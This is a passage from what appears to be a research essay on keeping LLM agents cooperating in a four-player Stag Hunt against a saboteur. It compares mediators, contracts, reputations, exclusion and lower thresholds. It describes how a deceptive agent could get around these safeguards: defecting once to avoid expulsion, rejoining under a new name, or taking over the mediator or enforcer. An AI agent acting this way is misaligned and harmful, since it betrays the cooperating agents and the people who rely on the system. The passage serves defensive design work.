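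The comparison is somewhat unfair because mediators and contracts were tested in only a single round. Repeated play with the same partner already reached 4.79, so records account for only part of the 4.96 result. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models three times and included no adversary. The results show that these remedies help self-interested agents cooperate, but not how well they work against a saboteur.

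Other systems build reputations differently. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) scores each agent on how much it contributed to earlier answers. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate each other's work, and the ratings help decide which agents take part in later tasks. Both methods need a way to tell good work from bad. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies agents that spread reputations through free-text gossip. Gossip can carry more detail than a score, but it is cheap talk, so a liar could use it to discredit honest agents.

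### Commitments that bind

A mediator can protect agents in the four-player Stag Hunt better than any message can. Suppose the mediator hunts stag for all four players if they all delegate their moves to it, and otherwise hunts hare for those that did. An agent that delegates then gets 10 points if everyone else does too and 3 if not, but never 0. A saboteur must either delegate and lose control of its move, or refuse and reveal itself before anyone has lost points.

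A contract can do something similar. Suppose all four players agree that anyone who hunts hare must give 3 points to each player who hunts stag. A stag hunter then gets 10 points if everyone joins and at least 3 if anyone doesn't, while a hare hunter never gets more than 3. Hunting stag is now at least as good as hunting hare whatever the others do, so the choice no longer depends on how much the agents trust each other. A saboteur that signs and then hunts hare while the other three hunt stag gives them 9 points in total and ends the round with −6.

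Neither a mediator nor a contract makes the hunt succeed, because the saboteur can refuse to delegate or sign. Both limit the damage to honest agents, which get 3 points each instead of 0. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts make cooperation stable for rational players, but refusing the contract and defecting is also stable.

Binding commitments also need an enforcer. A contract can't deter a saboteur that has no points to lose, so the players would have to deposit points first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an outside authority must know what the agents agreed before it can intervene correctly. It tests contracts ranging from formal to natural language and finds that LLM agents do poorly when bargaining is asymmetric. An attacker that took over the mediator or the enforcer could do more harm than a lying player, since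 it would control everyone's moves or points.

### Excluding a defector or needing fewer hunters

Excluding a constant saboteur works only if the other three players can hunt without it. If the rules still require the saboteur to take part, ignoring its messages isn't enough. The table compares the most that honest agents could earn over five rounds against a constant saboteur, assuming that they respond perfectly but trust it in the first round unless the remedy warns them.

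| Remedy | Successful hunts | Points per honest agent per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, switching to hare after the first betrayal | 0 of 5 | 2.4 |
| A record from earlier games | 0 of 5 | 3 |
| A mediator or the contract above | 0 of 5 | 3 |
| Exclusion after the first betrayal | 4 of 5 | 8 |
| Three of four hunters are enough | 5 of 5 | 10 |

Excluding players after a single defection would also remove many honest ones. In El Mir and colleagues' honest groups, agents hunted hare 11% of the time. If those choices were independent, 44% of honest agents would hunt hare at least once in five rounds, but 10% would do so at least twice. Waiting for a second defection would reduce the honest agents' average against the constant saboteur from 8 points to 6.6, if they hunt hare while they wait. In 81% of five-round games, this rule would catch a saboteur that defects half the time. An adversary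 that defected once and then stopped to avoid expulsion would spoil only one hunt.

Exclusion also requires stable identities. A player that can return under a new name loses nothing when the group expels it. A shared board without authentication, like the one in the July 2026 incident, would let an expelled player return this way.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents exclude others gradually. The agents form opinions of each other from their own encounters and from gossip, and use these opinions to decide whether to keep a connection. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, RepuNet depends on some agents being altruistic at the start, so it may not work as well when every agent is self-interested.

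Liu and colleagues' hunt already needs only three of five players, but its corrupted agents weren't deliberate saboteurs. None of El Mir and colleagues' 12 conditions included exclusion, a lower threshold or a binding commitment. Exclusion or a lower threshold would be simple to add to their game, since the controlling program computes the payoffs.

In a real task, the designer may not be able to choose how many agents must cooperate. If a job needs four agents, the designer can achieve the equivalent of a lower threshold by assigning five and accepting the work of any four that do their part.
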